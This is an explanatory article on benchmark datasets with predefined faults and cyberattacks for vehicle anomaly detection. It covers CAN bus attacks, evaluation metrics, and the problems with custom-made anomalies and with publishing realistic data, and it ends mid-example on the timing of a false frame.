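# Benchmark datasets with predefined faults and cyberattacks for anomaly detection in vehicles

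## What does an anomaly detector in a vehicle look for, and what makes a dataset a benchmark?

An anomaly detector in a vehicle automatically searches the data the vehicle produces and receives for departures from normal operation. The cause may be an attack or a fault, which is an unintended failure of a component, sensor or program. Much of this data passes between electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that control functions such as braking, steering and the running of the engine. A present-day vehicle has 70 to 100 ECUs, compared with two in the 1980s, according to *Systematic Review* (Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti, 2024), a survey of 203 papers on anomaly detection in vehicles. To test a detector, researchers need data in which they already know the anomalies, and several groups have published datasets for that purpose.

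Readings that are each possible can still be anomalous together. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024) separates point anomalies, which can be detected from a single reading, from collective anomalies, which can only be detected by comparing readings. In its example of a collective anomaly, the car can reach each of two successive speeds, but it cannot accelerate fast enough to get from one to the other between readings. A detector that only checks whether each speed is within range would miss this.

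### Where anomalies appear

Of the papers that Solaas and colleagues reviewed, 78 dealt with the CAN bus, 27 with readings from the vehicle's internal sensors, 26 with camera images and 11 with networks of connected vehicles. The review left out detectors trained on labelled anomalies, so the counts cover only part of the field.

The CAN bus (Controller Area Network), which Bosch began developing in 1983, is shared wiring over which ECUs send short messages, called frames, that every ECU on the bus receives. Each frame opens with an identifier (ID) that describes its content but not its sender (Cho and Shin, *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, 2016). CAN also has no authentication, so a receiver cannot check where a frame came from. Most IDs recur at a fixed interval, and this regularity helps a detector. But the detector has a lot of traffic to judge.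 The logs used at the truck maker Scania for *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (Sundfeldt, Widstam and colleagues, 2025) average one frame every 0.095 milliseconds, or over 10,000 a second. Public logs from three passenger cars have about 2,000 a second.

Newer vehicles add automotive Ethernet. In *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN*, Wiemer and Wagner (2026), of the suppliers Bosch and ETAS, describe a move to "zonal" designs, in which each controller serves the devices physically near it and a switched Ethernet backbone joins the controllers. CAN remains in use at the edges of the network. *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars* (2021) modelled such a design on the message list of a production car and found that 201 of the car's 416 CAN IDs had to cross the backbone. Ethernet also carries its own traffic, often in a format called SOME/IP, which lets one ECU request a service from another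 or subscribe to its updates. In *SISSA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) consider this traffic much less predictable than CAN traffic, which makes normal behaviour harder to define.

Anomalies can also start in the sensors, before any network is involved. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces these errors step by step. False satellite signals shift the vehicle's estimated position, and if the software gives the satellite reading more weight than its other sensors, the planned path may leave the road. If both the camera and lidar (laser ranging) miss an object, the vehicle can collide with it.

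The last place is V2X, the radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed at regular intervals, and receivers can authenticate these broadcasts. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) stress in *VeReMi* that an authentic message can still be false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) lists typical forms: a vehicle repeats one fixed position, adds a constant offset to its true position, sends random positions or speeds, or sends correct values late. A receiver can compare the distance between two reported positions with the reported speed, a test that the *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) calls plausibility. It can also use its own lidar and radar to check for a car at the reported position,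 as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes, though bad weather or buildings may block the view.

### One frame, decoded

According to the field-by-field layout in *ByCAN* (2024), a standard CAN frame has 44 bits of framing around at most 64 bits of data. The framing includes the 11-bit ID, a 4-bit length code and a 15-bit checksum. If two ECUs start sending at once, the frame with the lower ID goes first. A later variant, CAN FD, allows 64 bytes of data instead of 8.

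The data field usually holds several signals, each representing one physical quantity such as wheel speed. For example, an invented frame with ID 0x1A0 could carry the eight hexadecimal data bytes 1F 40 82 FF 9C 00 00 07.

| Bytes | Content | Raw number | Conversion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F 40 | engine speed, unsigned | 8,000 | × 0.25 | 2,000 rpm |
| 82 | coolant temperature, unsigned | 130 | − 40 | 90 °C |
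| FF 9C | steering angle, signed | −100 | × 0.1 | −10° |
| 00 00 | unused | | | |
| 07 | message counter | 7 | none | 7 |

The frame does not contain the information in the middle columns. Decoding a signal requires knowing its start bit, length and byte order, whether it can be negative, and the scale and offset that convert the raw number into a physical unit. Swapping the two engine-speed bytes in the same frame would give 4,104 rpm, and reading the steering angle as unsigned would give 6,544 degrees.

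Manufacturers keep these rules in a secret database file, usually in the DBC format. The rules change with make, model, year and trim level, so the work of decoding one car rarely carries over to another. *CAN-D* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for recovering the rules from recorded traffic, argues that the secrecy holds back defensive research but does not stop a determined attacker, who can work out a few signals by hand. The secrecy has also limited the use of decoded signals in published detectors. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) sorted 30 of them by input: 14 relied on the timing or order of frames, 6 on the undecoded data bits, and only 3 on decoded signals. Without the DBC file, a researcher can still notice that frames with the ID 0x1A0 arrive too often, but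 it is much harder to notice that the engine speed does not fit the road speed.

### Faults and attacks

Engineers handle faults under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, and attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. Research is similarly divided. In the review by Solaas and colleagues, 102 papers focused on security, 64 on safety and 36 on both. A detector of attacks is called an intrusion detection system (IDS).

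A fault and an attack can produce the same anomaly. *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* (2020) considers five forms of anomalous sensor reading and notes that false data injected over the CAN bus can produce any of them. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, gives the example of a satellite receiver that reports wrong positions in a tunnel without any attack. It found that most methods for detecting sensor attacks cannot tell an attack from a faulty measurement. CAN's own error checks catch damaged frames, but Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed (2026) point out in *Phantom of the Masquerade* that these checks cannot distinguish malicious manipulation from a benign fault.

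It makes sense for one detector to look for both faults and cyberattacks, because a warning that the engine speed has suddenly become implausible is useful even before anyone knows the cause. The right response depends on the cause, since a worn sensor needs replacing and a compromised ECU needs isolating. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, therefore want a system to identify what kind of anomaly it has detected, and *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) warns that the wrong corrective action can make the damage worse.

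Liu and colleagues built a detector of this kind for Ethernet traffic. It classifies an ECU's communication as normal operation, hardware failure or attack, with F1 scores (explained below) of 99.8% on failures and 100% on attacks. However, they generated the data themselves and drew the hardware failures from a statistical model of how components age. The scores show that the detector can separate the classes in this generated data, but not that it can recognise a real ECU as it fails.

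### Three kinds of attack and their traces

CAN research mostly classifies attacks using a scheme that goes back to Cho and Shin. Suppose an invented frame, 0x1A0, normally arrives 50 times a second and carries an engine speed of 2,000 rpm.

In a fabrication attack, the attacker adds false frames to the traffic while the genuine sender keeps transmitting. Crude versions flood the bus, which shortens the gaps between all frames, or use IDs that never appear in the car's normal traffic. The subtlest version adds one false frame for each genuine one and changes only the bits of a single signal. Even then, 0x1A0 arrives 100 times a second instead of 50, and the engine speed reading jumps between 2,000 and, say, 5,000 rpm.

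A suspension attack stops a genuine sender's frames, so 0x1A0 appears less often or not at all. This harms systems that depend on the missing data. Sundfeldt and colleagues give the example of a power-steering unit that no longer reports the steering angle, which stability control needs.

A masquerade attack combines suspension and fabrication. The attacker silences the genuine sender and sends false frames in its place at the normal rate. The log shows 50 frames a second and a steady 5,000 rpm, and only the other signals, such as road speed and gear, reveal that something is wrong. The best-known case is the remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015, after which Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. According to Verma and colleagues, the Jeep's brake controller turned off its collision-prevention function when it received conflicting messages, so fabrication alone did not work and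 the researchers attacking the Jeep had to suspend the genuine messages first.

Verma and colleagues call an attack timing-transparent if it disturbs the usual rhythm or mix of IDs, as fabrication and suspension do, and timing-opaque if it does not. This distinction matters more for testing than the names of the attacks. A detector that only counts frames can do very well on timing-transparent attacks but cannot detect timing-opaque ones, which requires examining the data bytes or the sender's electrical properties. Much early work was never tested on timing-opaque attacks. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) cites a review of 42 detectors which found that 86% of the works concentrated on fabrication and 7% on masquerade, although later work has shifted towards masquerade.

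Masquerade attacks also vary in how hard they are to detect. Ameen and colleagues' detector identified large changes to frequently sent signals almost perfectly, but did worse when the attack changed a single bit or a rarely sent ID. Papers also classify attacks slightly differently. Sundfeldt and colleagues, for instance, count replay, in which old genuine frames reappear later, as a fourth mechanism.

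### Learning from normal data or from labelled attacks

Some detectors work from fixed rules or known attack patterns. Most recent ones learn from data, in one of two ways.

Supervised training uses examples of both normal and anomalous traffic, each with a label, meaning a record of which messages or time intervals are anomalous. The detector learns the boundary between them. Normal-only training uses recordings of undisturbed driving. A typical model learns to predict the next engine speed from the last few seconds of traffic, and raises an alarm if the real value lies too far from the prediction. Someone has to decide how far is too far, and a tighter threshold catches more anomalies at the price of more false alarms. (The literature disagrees on the name. Özdemir and colleagues file normal-only training under "semi-supervised", others under "unsupervised".)

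Supervised detectors can miss attacks that were absent from their training data, but they don't miss all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on ordinary computer networks in which Sarhan and colleagues withheld whole classes of attack from training. The detectors still caught most of the withheld classes, but failed on some whose features differed markedly from those of the attacks they had learned. Detectors trained only on normal data don't depend on known attacks, but *UNAD+* (2026), also about computer networks, cautions that their output often needs further refinement before anyone can rely on it.

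The training method determines what a dataset must contain. Training only on normal data requires long and varied recordings of clean driving, or the detector will mistake an unfamiliar but normal event, such as an emergency stop, for an attack. Supervised training requires labelled anomalies, and preferably other kinds of anomaly reserved for testing. Testing either kind of detector requires labelled data.

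### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a recording consists of 10,000 short stretches of traffic, 100 of them anomalous, and a detector gives a verdict on each.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Normal | 40 false positives | 9,860 true negatives |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, here 80 / (80 + 40) = 0.67. Recall is the share of anomalies that raised an alarm, here 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two, a detector cannot get a high F1 by raising an alarm all the time.

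Accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, is 99.4% in this example, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.0%. Even so, 21 papers in the review by Solaas and colleagues reported only accuracy.

F1 ignores the true negatives, so everything depends on which class counts as "positive". Koltai and colleagues came across a widely cited paper whose results table appeared to have the true positives and true negatives interchanged, which inflated the scores computed from it; its authors confirmed the inconsistency. The same slip in the table above would lift F1 from 0.73 to 0.997. (Other measures, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, use all four counts.)

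### From recording to benchmark

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove cut into a surface as a fixed reference for measuring heights. In machine learning, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task and that a research community chooses as a shared framework for comparing models. A log of CAN traffic with some attacks in it does not meet this definition without metrics and a community that has chosen it for comparing models.

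A benchmark dataset first needs labels, which depend on predefined anomalies. These are faults or attacks that the dataset's makers introduced and documented so that every user tests on the same ones. The dataset also needs a specific task. "Find the attacks" is too vague, because one group may classify single frames, another may classify one-second windows, and a third may also identify the type of attack.

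A benchmark also fixes the split between training and test data for everyone, which matters because the split is easy to get wrong. Many detectors read traffic through overlapping windows. If each window holds 100 frames and starts 10 frames after the last, neighbouring windows share 90 frames, so a random split puts near-copies of the training windows in the test set. Ameen and colleagues avoid this by dividing each recording in time before they cut it into windows.

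The scoring rule has to specify what is counted as well as the formula. If a masquerade attack on frame 0x1A0 lasts five seconds and produces 250 false frames, a detector that flags only one of them has a recall of 0.4% when frames are counted and 100% when attacks are counted.

A dataset can meet all these conditions and still be a poor benchmark if it does not resemble the data a detector would encounter in use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) lists this requirement alongside a task that matches the real one. In 2024, Solaas and colleagues called for vehicle benchmark datasets with predefined anomalies or cyberattacks. Two years later, Koltai and colleagues found that researchers had not consistently adopted any, and that many still used data nobody else could obtain.

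## What goes wrong when each research group makes its own anomalies?

A research group with a new detector and no labelled data often takes a recording of normal driving, alters some of the readings and tests the detector on the result. This takes little work, and the group knows exactly where the anomalies are. But the score depends on the alterations as well as the detector. If a second group alters its recording differently, nobody can tell from the two scores which detector is better. Repeating either experiment also requires the altered data or an exact description of it.

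### How common the practice is

The most detailed count comes from Solaas and colleagues. In September 2023 they searched five scholarly databases for papers from the preceding decade and found 2,160 records. They removed 790 duplicates, screened the remaining 1,370 by title and abstract, read 393 papers in full and kept 203. Only 38 of those, or 19%, used a dataset with predefined attacks. A separate count covers how the anomalies came about:

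| Origin of the anomalies | Papers |
|---|---|
| Random changes to existing data, or random insertion of outliers | 48 |
| Attacks on a vehicle or laboratory set-up during recording | 41 |
| Simulated attacks | 28 |
| Output of an algorithm, such as a generative neural network | 24 |
| Real anomalies | 11 |
| No clear explanation | 50 |

The 11 papers with real anomalies mostly dealt with potholes, cracks and other road surface damage. None of the 203 papers used an attack that a real attacker had made on a vehicle in use. In a quarter of the papers, readers cannot tell how the anomalies got into the data.

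The 19% covers only the papers Solaas and colleagues reviewed, and is probably too low for the whole field. They searched for "vehicle\*" together with "anomaly detection", so they may have missed papers that use only "intrusion detection" or "misbehavior detection", both common terms in work on CAN and V2X attacks. They also excluded supervised detectors, whose developers have the most reason to choose a dataset that already contains labelled anomalies.

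The review also contains errors. Its table of datasets lists VeReMi, a set of V2X message logs, as an image dataset. For a dataset named ROAD, it cites a collection of images, although one of the two papers under that entry is about CAN bus intrusions. The counts in the table above add up to 202, not 203. These errors are too small to change the overall pattern among the papers reviewed, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

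An older survey reached a similar complaint by a different route. Rajbahadur, Malton and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Anomaly Detection for Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity and Safety*, started from a wider set of keywords, which included "intrusion detection" and "misbehavior detection", and then followed citations in both directions until no new relevant papers turned up. Of the 65 papers they collected, 37 used simulated data. Only 4 compared the new detector with a baseline, meaning an existing method that serves as a yardstick. (Their count of papers with real data is unreliable: they give 19 in one place and 28 in another.)

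Solaas and colleagues found 136 papers that trained on real data, 50 on simulated data and 15 on both. Real data is more common there than in the 2018 survey, but the two collections differ too much to show a trend. More than half of the 65 papers in the 2018 survey dealt with V2X, and none of those used real data. The later review is dominated by CAN research, where real recordings are easier to make. Solaas and colleagues also counted a recording as real if the driving was real, even when researchers had simulated the attacks afterwards.

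### Real messages with invented errors

Many researchers have used real driving data of this kind from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a trial of V2X radios in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The trial began in August 2012 and involved about 3,000 vehicles, which broadcast their speed, location and direction ten times a second, according to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Transportation. Two months of the data are public, dated between October 2012 and April 2013 according to the catalogue entry for the Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Pilot Model Deployment Data* (2014). The department cut off the beginnings and ends of trips to protect the drivers' privacy.

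The fact sheet suggests uses such as estimating travel times and finding dangerous spots on the road, but not anomaly detection. The data also came without anomalies. Even so, Solaas and colleagues list nine papers that used it, more than for any other public dataset in their table except the Car-Hacking dataset of CAN traffic.

In *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2019) altered the data themselves because they knew of no public set of connected-vehicle trajectories with anomalous sensor readings. They added single spikes, bursts of noise, constant offsets and gradual drifts. Eziama, Awin and colleagues (2020) use a similar list of spikes, offsets and drifts in *Detection and Identification of Malicious Cyber-Attacks*. The shared names are helpful, but each group still decides how large an offset is, how long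 it lasts and how often one occurs. Other groups use no real messages at all. *Location Anomalies Detection for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) trains a neural network on simulated normal traffic and then adds its own abnormalities to the test data.

### One detector, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much the size of an anomaly matters. Suppose a detector predicts a car's speed and subtracts the prediction from the reported speed to get a residual. In normal driving, the residual follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The detector raises an alarm when the residual is more than 1.5 m/s, or three standard deviations, from zero. Normal readings trigger a false alarm 0.27% of the time, or about once every 37 seconds at ten readings a second.

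One group tests this detector by adding 5 m/s to some of the reported speeds. The residuals for those readings centre on 5 m/s, seven standard deviations above the threshold, so practically every one triggers an alarm. Another group adds 0.5 m/s. Its residuals centre on 0.5 m/s, two standard deviations below the threshold, so about 2.3% of them trigger an alarm.

| Added offset | Share of altered readings that trigger an alarm |
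|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2.3% |
| 1 m/s | 15.9% |
| 1.5 m/s | 50% |
| 2 m/s | 84.1% |
| 3 m/s | 99.9% |
| 5 m/s | practically 100% |

The detector is the same in every row. The first group would conclude that it catches every anomaly and the second that it is nearly useless, even though neither made a mistake.

The problem is worse when readers compare two detectors, because the better one can have the lower published score. Suppose a second detector's residuals have a standard deviation of only 0.25 m/s, so its makers can set the threshold at 0.75 m/s without causing more false alarms. It catches 15.9% of the 0.5 m/s offsets, seven times as many as the first detector. But if its makers test it on those offsets while the first detector's makers use 5 m/s offsets, the published recall is 16% for the better detector and 100% for the worse one.

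A common test at 0.5 m/s would rank the two detectors correctly, but one at 5 m/s would not, because both would score 100%. Sharing the data is therefore not enough if the anomalies are too easy to detect. The Car-Hacking dataset may have this problem too, since scores on it are near-perfect.

Duration is another free choice. If the 0.5 m/s offset lasts ten seconds and the errors in successive readings are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 readings triggers an alarm. Counted by whole attacks, recall is then 90% instead of 2.3%. (The detector would also raise a false alarm in about 24% of normal ten-second stretches, which a report of recall alone would hide.)

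### The same effect in published results

Wang and colleagues' experiment is a real example of this effect. They took ten minutes of speed data from one Safety Pilot vehicle, 400 seconds for training and 200 for testing, and treated that vehicle as the car in front. They then simulated a second car behind it, using a standard formula for how a vehicle keeps its distance, and put the anomalies into the second car's readings. The Safety Pilot trial had about 3,000 vehicles, but the experiment used data from only one of them, and the readings under test came from a simulated car.

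All their detectors predict the second car's position and speed with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a running estimate. The simplest detector ignores the car in front and applies a chi-square test, which raises an alarm when the prediction error is large compared with its expected spread. A better one uses the distance-keeping formula in its predictions. The detector that Wang and colleagues propose also replaces the chi-square test with a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of normal errors from normal data.

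They set the size of the anomalies with one parameter. For spikes, noise and offsets it is the variance of a bell curve around zero from which they drew the errors, and for drifts it is the upper limit. They scored the detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a detector rates a random anomalous reading as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With no communication delay, they obtained these results:

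| Size parameter | Chi-square, ignoring the car in front | Chi-square, using the car in front | One-class machine, using the car in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 0.1 | 0.776 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| 0.05 | 0.729 | 0.923 | 0.936 |

The simplest detector's AUC falls from a respectable 0.906 to a poor 0.729 purely because the anomalies shrink. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain the drop, since AUC covers all thresholds. The proposed detector's lead over the simplest one also grows, from 0.075 to 0.207. The size of the anomalies therefore changes both how good a detector looks and how much of an advance it seems to be. Wang and colleagues deserve credit for reporting three sizes, since results for only one would not have shown this.

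Some of the smallest anomalies may be impossible for any detector to find. With a parameter of 0.05, about a third of the constant offsets in speed would be smaller than 0.1 m/s, because they are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. They are still labelled as anomalies, so a detector loses points for missing them.

Comparing results across papers is harder still, even when the researchers are the same. *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* is by the same three researchers and uses the Safety Pilot data again. Both papers report results for a Kalman filter with the same distance-keeping formula and a chi-square test, at a size parameter of 0.1 and an average delay of 1.5 seconds. The AUC is 0.920 in the earlier paper and 0.576 in the later one, which is not much better than guessing.

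New random anomalies can hardly explain so large a gap. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 random sets in the later paper, the AUC varied with a standard deviation of only 0.034. The cause could be that the earlier filter also adjusts its own estimates of noise, or that the two papers treat the delay differently. Finding out would require rerunning both detectors on one fixed dataset.

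Scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.034 when only the random draw changed, so a lead of one or two points between papers with separately made anomalies is very weak evidence that one method is better.

### Repeating someone else's experiment

A written description of the anomalies is a poor substitute for the data. Wang and colleagues describe their procedure more fully than many, with pseudocode, but a reader trying to rebuild it would still have to guess. In the pseudocode, their "anomaly rate", 5% in the later paper, is the chance that a new anomaly starts at a given reading, although the name suggests the share of readings that are anomalous. Three of the four types last for a random time of up to 20 readings, so a 5% chance of starting would make about 30% of a sensor's readings anomalous.

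The pseudocode also draws the random number that decides whether a sensor is anomalous only once per sensor, before the loop over time. Followed literally, it would make each sensor anomalous either all the time or never. The mistake is presumably in the write-up, not the program. Wang and colleagues link to a dataset online, so others don't have to guess how it was made. Most groups provide less information. In the review by Solaas and colleagues, 47 of the 203 papers described the size of their data, 14 said when the data were collected, and 9 shared their models. At most nine papers can therefore have combined a shared model with a dataset of predefined attacks, which makes an experiment easiest to repeat.

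A group that reuses another's anomalies can compare its detector directly with the earlier one. *Anomaly Detection in Automated Vehicles Using Multistage Attention-based Convolutional Neural Network* (Javed, Usman and colleagues, 2020) tests a neural network on a version of the Safety Pilot data to which van Wyk and colleagues had already added four types of anomaly. The signals are speed from the speedometer, speed from satellite positioning, and acceleration. On data with a single type of anomaly, the paper reports F1 gains over the earlier detector ranging from 0.37% for constant offsets to 2.54% for spikes. Gains this small would be hard to interpret if the two detectors had been tested on different anomalies.

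The altered data was still not a benchmark. Javed and colleagues describe their own split, with 75% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 15% for testing, so the comparison is fair only if the earlier detector was given an equivalent test. Their network was also trained on labelled examples of the same four anomaly types. This makes it a supervised detector, though Solaas and colleagues included it in a review meant to exclude those. The scores measure how well the network recognises more anomalies from the same generator, which is a narrower ability than recognising a failing speedometer.

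### When custom anomalies make sense

The best argument for custom anomalies is that a test should contain what the detector is supposed to catch. Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can reach and change. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume in their tests that the data from the car in front are true and only the following car's own readings can be false. They acknowledge that an attacker who falsified both consistently could escape detection. A public dataset built on other assumptions might not test their detector at all.

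New attacks also require new data. Solaas and colleagues themselves want shared datasets to include new types of attack as researchers discover them, so someone has to produce the first examples.

This defence justifies only the claim that a certain detector catches a certain attack, of a stated size and duration, under stated assumptions. It does not justify ranking the detector above others that were tested on different anomalies. Running the older detectors on the new anomalies helps, but nearly all the papers in the 2018 survey failed to do this. Even then, the authors choose the test and have a strong incentive to tune their own detector more carefully than a rival's. The next group to publish will have to start again unless it can get the data.

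The defence also depends on the threat being new. Lebaku, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, simulated ten cars on a single-lane road for 3,000 seconds. In one of their attacks, a car perceives the gap to another as ten times its true length. They justify the new data by saying that earlier studies had not examined vehicles that send false locations to their neighbours. But their literature review describes a simulation of 150 vehicles in Bristol with that kind of false data, and VeReMi, which contains false positions, had been public for years, so they could have tested on existing data as well as their own.

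Outsiders may also learn little from a custom test. Lebaku and colleagues report how accurately two models predict the cars' positions, and they plot what the attacks do to the traffic, but they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the models catch the attacks. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of prediction errors on normal driving, so about 5% of normal cases would exceed it. If the detector ran once a second, that would mean about three false alarms a minute.

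A special threat model does not explain why the altered data should stay private when the original recording is public, as the Safety Pilot data are. But for a manufacturer, a test on confidential recordings of its own cars may be the best basis for deciding which detector to install in them, since rankings can change from one dataset to another and there may be no public log that resembles the manufacturer's own traffic. Outsiders still cannot check the score or compare it with other results.

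## How are faults and attacks put into a dataset, and why is realistic data hard to publish?

To publish a benchmark, researchers first have to produce the anomalies. They can interfere with a car while somebody drives it, use a program to generate both the traffic and the attack without a car, or choose one of several methods in between. Generally, the more exactly they control the anomaly, the less of the data comes from the vehicle.

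| Method | Known exactly | Lost | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a moving vehicle | False frames, visible effect on the car | Exact repetition, attacks too dangerous for the road | Log of the attacking device |
| Vehicle on a dynamometer | False frames, visible effect on the car | Traffic and road conditions | Log of the attacking device, or start and end times |
| Parked vehicle | False frames, some effects | Signals that change only during driving | Log of the attacking device |
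| Laboratory bench | False frames, competition for the bus | Response of a complete vehicle | Separate file of false frames |
| Edited recording | Every change to the recording | Response of the vehicle, often correct timing | Editing program |
| Full simulation | Every value | Whatever the simulation's makers left out | Simulation program |
| Generative model | Training data | Assurance that a vehicle could produce the output | Labels in the training data |

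### From the road to the computer

Attacks on a moving car give the most faithful recordings, because the car, the driver and the surrounding traffic can all respond. For *CAN-MIRGU*, Rajapaksha, Madzudzo and colleagues (2024) injected false frames into a car under real driving conditions and confirmed the physical effects, but they only simulated the suspension and masquerade attacks.

A dynamometer is a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, so researchers can attack a car at speed without endangering other road users. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used one for its ROAD dataset, which Verma, Bridges and colleagues (2024) present in *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data and introduction of the ROAD dataset*. Their recording software could not label single frames, so the labels give the start and end of each attack and the ID and data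 of the false frames, which users can then identify in the recording. Gazdag, Ferenc and Buttyán (2023) point out in *CrySyS dataset of CAN traffic logs containing fabrication and masquerade attacks* that data from a dynamometer lack real traffic situations. A detector may also learn to recognise the rollers instead of the attack, unless the dataset includes normal driving on the same rollers.

Recording a parked car is cheaper, but much of its network traffic hardly changes. Buscemi, Turcanu and colleagues (2022), in *On Frame Fingerprinting and Controller Area Networks Security in Connected Vehicles*, examined ten-second recordings from parked cars of 427 models. The data never changed for 53.8% of frame IDs. A detector trained on driving data may raise an alarm simply because the car is standing still. The Car-Hacking dataset has this problem. Verma and colleagues decoded its signals and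 found that the car was moving in the normal recording but not during the attacks.

Researchers can build a small CAN bus by connecting a few devices on a laboratory bench. Pollicino, Stabili and Marchetti (2023) did this for safety reasons in *Performance comparison of timing-based anomaly detectors for Controller Area Network*. One device replayed traffic from a Volvo V40, a second carried out the attacks and a third recorded the result. All the sending devices used ordinary CAN hardware, so delays, retransmissions and competition for the bus occurred as they would in a car. However, the replayed traffic was recorded beforehand, so it cannot change in response to the attack. Gazdag and colleagues used a similar bench and saved the false frames in a separate file, which gives each one an exact label.

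Other benches contain real electronic control units (ECUs). *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) describes attacks on a bus with three ECUs, as well as attacks created by modifying normal recordings. In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, real ECUs run against a simulated vehicle, and researchers can introduce both faults and attacks.

Editing a recording requires just a program. For their masquerade attacks, Gazdag and colleagues changed only the bytes that carry road speed or engine speed. Using both the bench and the editing program, they turned 26 recordings of normal driving into 1,248 attacked versions, far more than anyone could practically record in a car. Editing can also produce faults. Adding a constant to a signal imitates a badly calibrated sensor, and deleting an ECU's frames imitates a failed ECU.

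Full simulation gives complete control over the data. SynCAN, a dataset from Bosch, contains almost 25 hours of artificial signal values, with every simulated intrusion labeled. Its makers found the artificial data "somewhat 'cleaner'" than real data. It also contains no raw frames, which makes it of little use for detectors that work directly on frames, as Koltai and colleagues note.

A generative model learns from existing data and produces more data like it. *Driving Privacy Forward* (2024) uses one to protect drivers' privacy rather than to create attacks. Its model is a tabular variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each row of a table into a few numbers and rebuild the row from them. Given new random numbers, it generates new rows. In its standard form, it generates each row separately, so neighbouring rows of sensor readings can each be plausible without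 forming a plausible drive. A model trained on labelled attacks could generate more rows with the same label, but the new attack might not work despite its label.

### What counts as a real attack

Verma and colleagues distinguish the source of the traffic from the source of the attack. Traffic is real if it comes from a vehicle and synthetic if it comes from something built to imitate one. An attack is real if somebody tampered with messages on a working bus, and simulated if somebody altered the log afterwards. All four combinations exist, and a dataset from Eindhoven University of Technology provides two of them.

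| | Real traffic | Synthetic traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Car-Hacking: false frames injected into a car | Eindhoven: false frames injected on a bench |
| Simulated attack | Eindhoven: edited recordings from two cars | SynCAN: artificial signals and attacks |

Replaying real traffic on a bench does not fit neatly into this table. Gazdag and colleagues class their bench attacks as real, while Pollicino and colleagues, with nearly the same set-up, say they simulated theirs. The word "real" may mean only that the false frames crossed a physical wire, so a reader needs to know what the researchers did.

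The main argument for real attacks, given in *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (2024), is that they are known to have affected the vehicle. This holds only if somebody watched the vehicle and recorded what happened. According to Verma and colleagues, the makers of the earlier public datasets generally did not verify the physical effects.

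Verma and colleagues found six public datasets with labelled attacks that predated ROAD, and none contained real attacks on real traffic other than fabrication attacks. Published tests reflect this shortage. Verma and colleagues cite a survey by Loukas and colleagues of 17 detection papers, of which six used real attacks on real traffic, eight used simulated attacks or traffic, and three used no test data.

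### How a false frame upsets the timing

The Eindhoven group added frames to its recordings by hand and adjusted the timestamps. An invented example shows why this is hard to do correctly. A CAN bus carries one frame at a time, and the lowest waiting ID goes first. Suppose the bus carries 500,000 bits a second. A frame with eight bytes of data has 108 bits, and at least three bits of silence must follow it, so it occupies the bus for 111 bits, or 0.222 milliseconds. (CAN also adds some bits for synchronisation, which this example ignores.)

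The original recording contains three frames back to back. To place a false copy of 0x1A0 soon after the genuine one, a researcher pastes it in at 10.100 milliseconds.

| Frame | Start in the original recording (ms) | Start after pasting (ms) | Start on a real bus (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x1A0, genuine | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| 0x1A0, false | – | 10.100 | 10.222 |
| 0x2B0 | 10.222 | 10.222 | 10.444 |
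| 0x300 | 10.444 | 10.444 | 10.666 |

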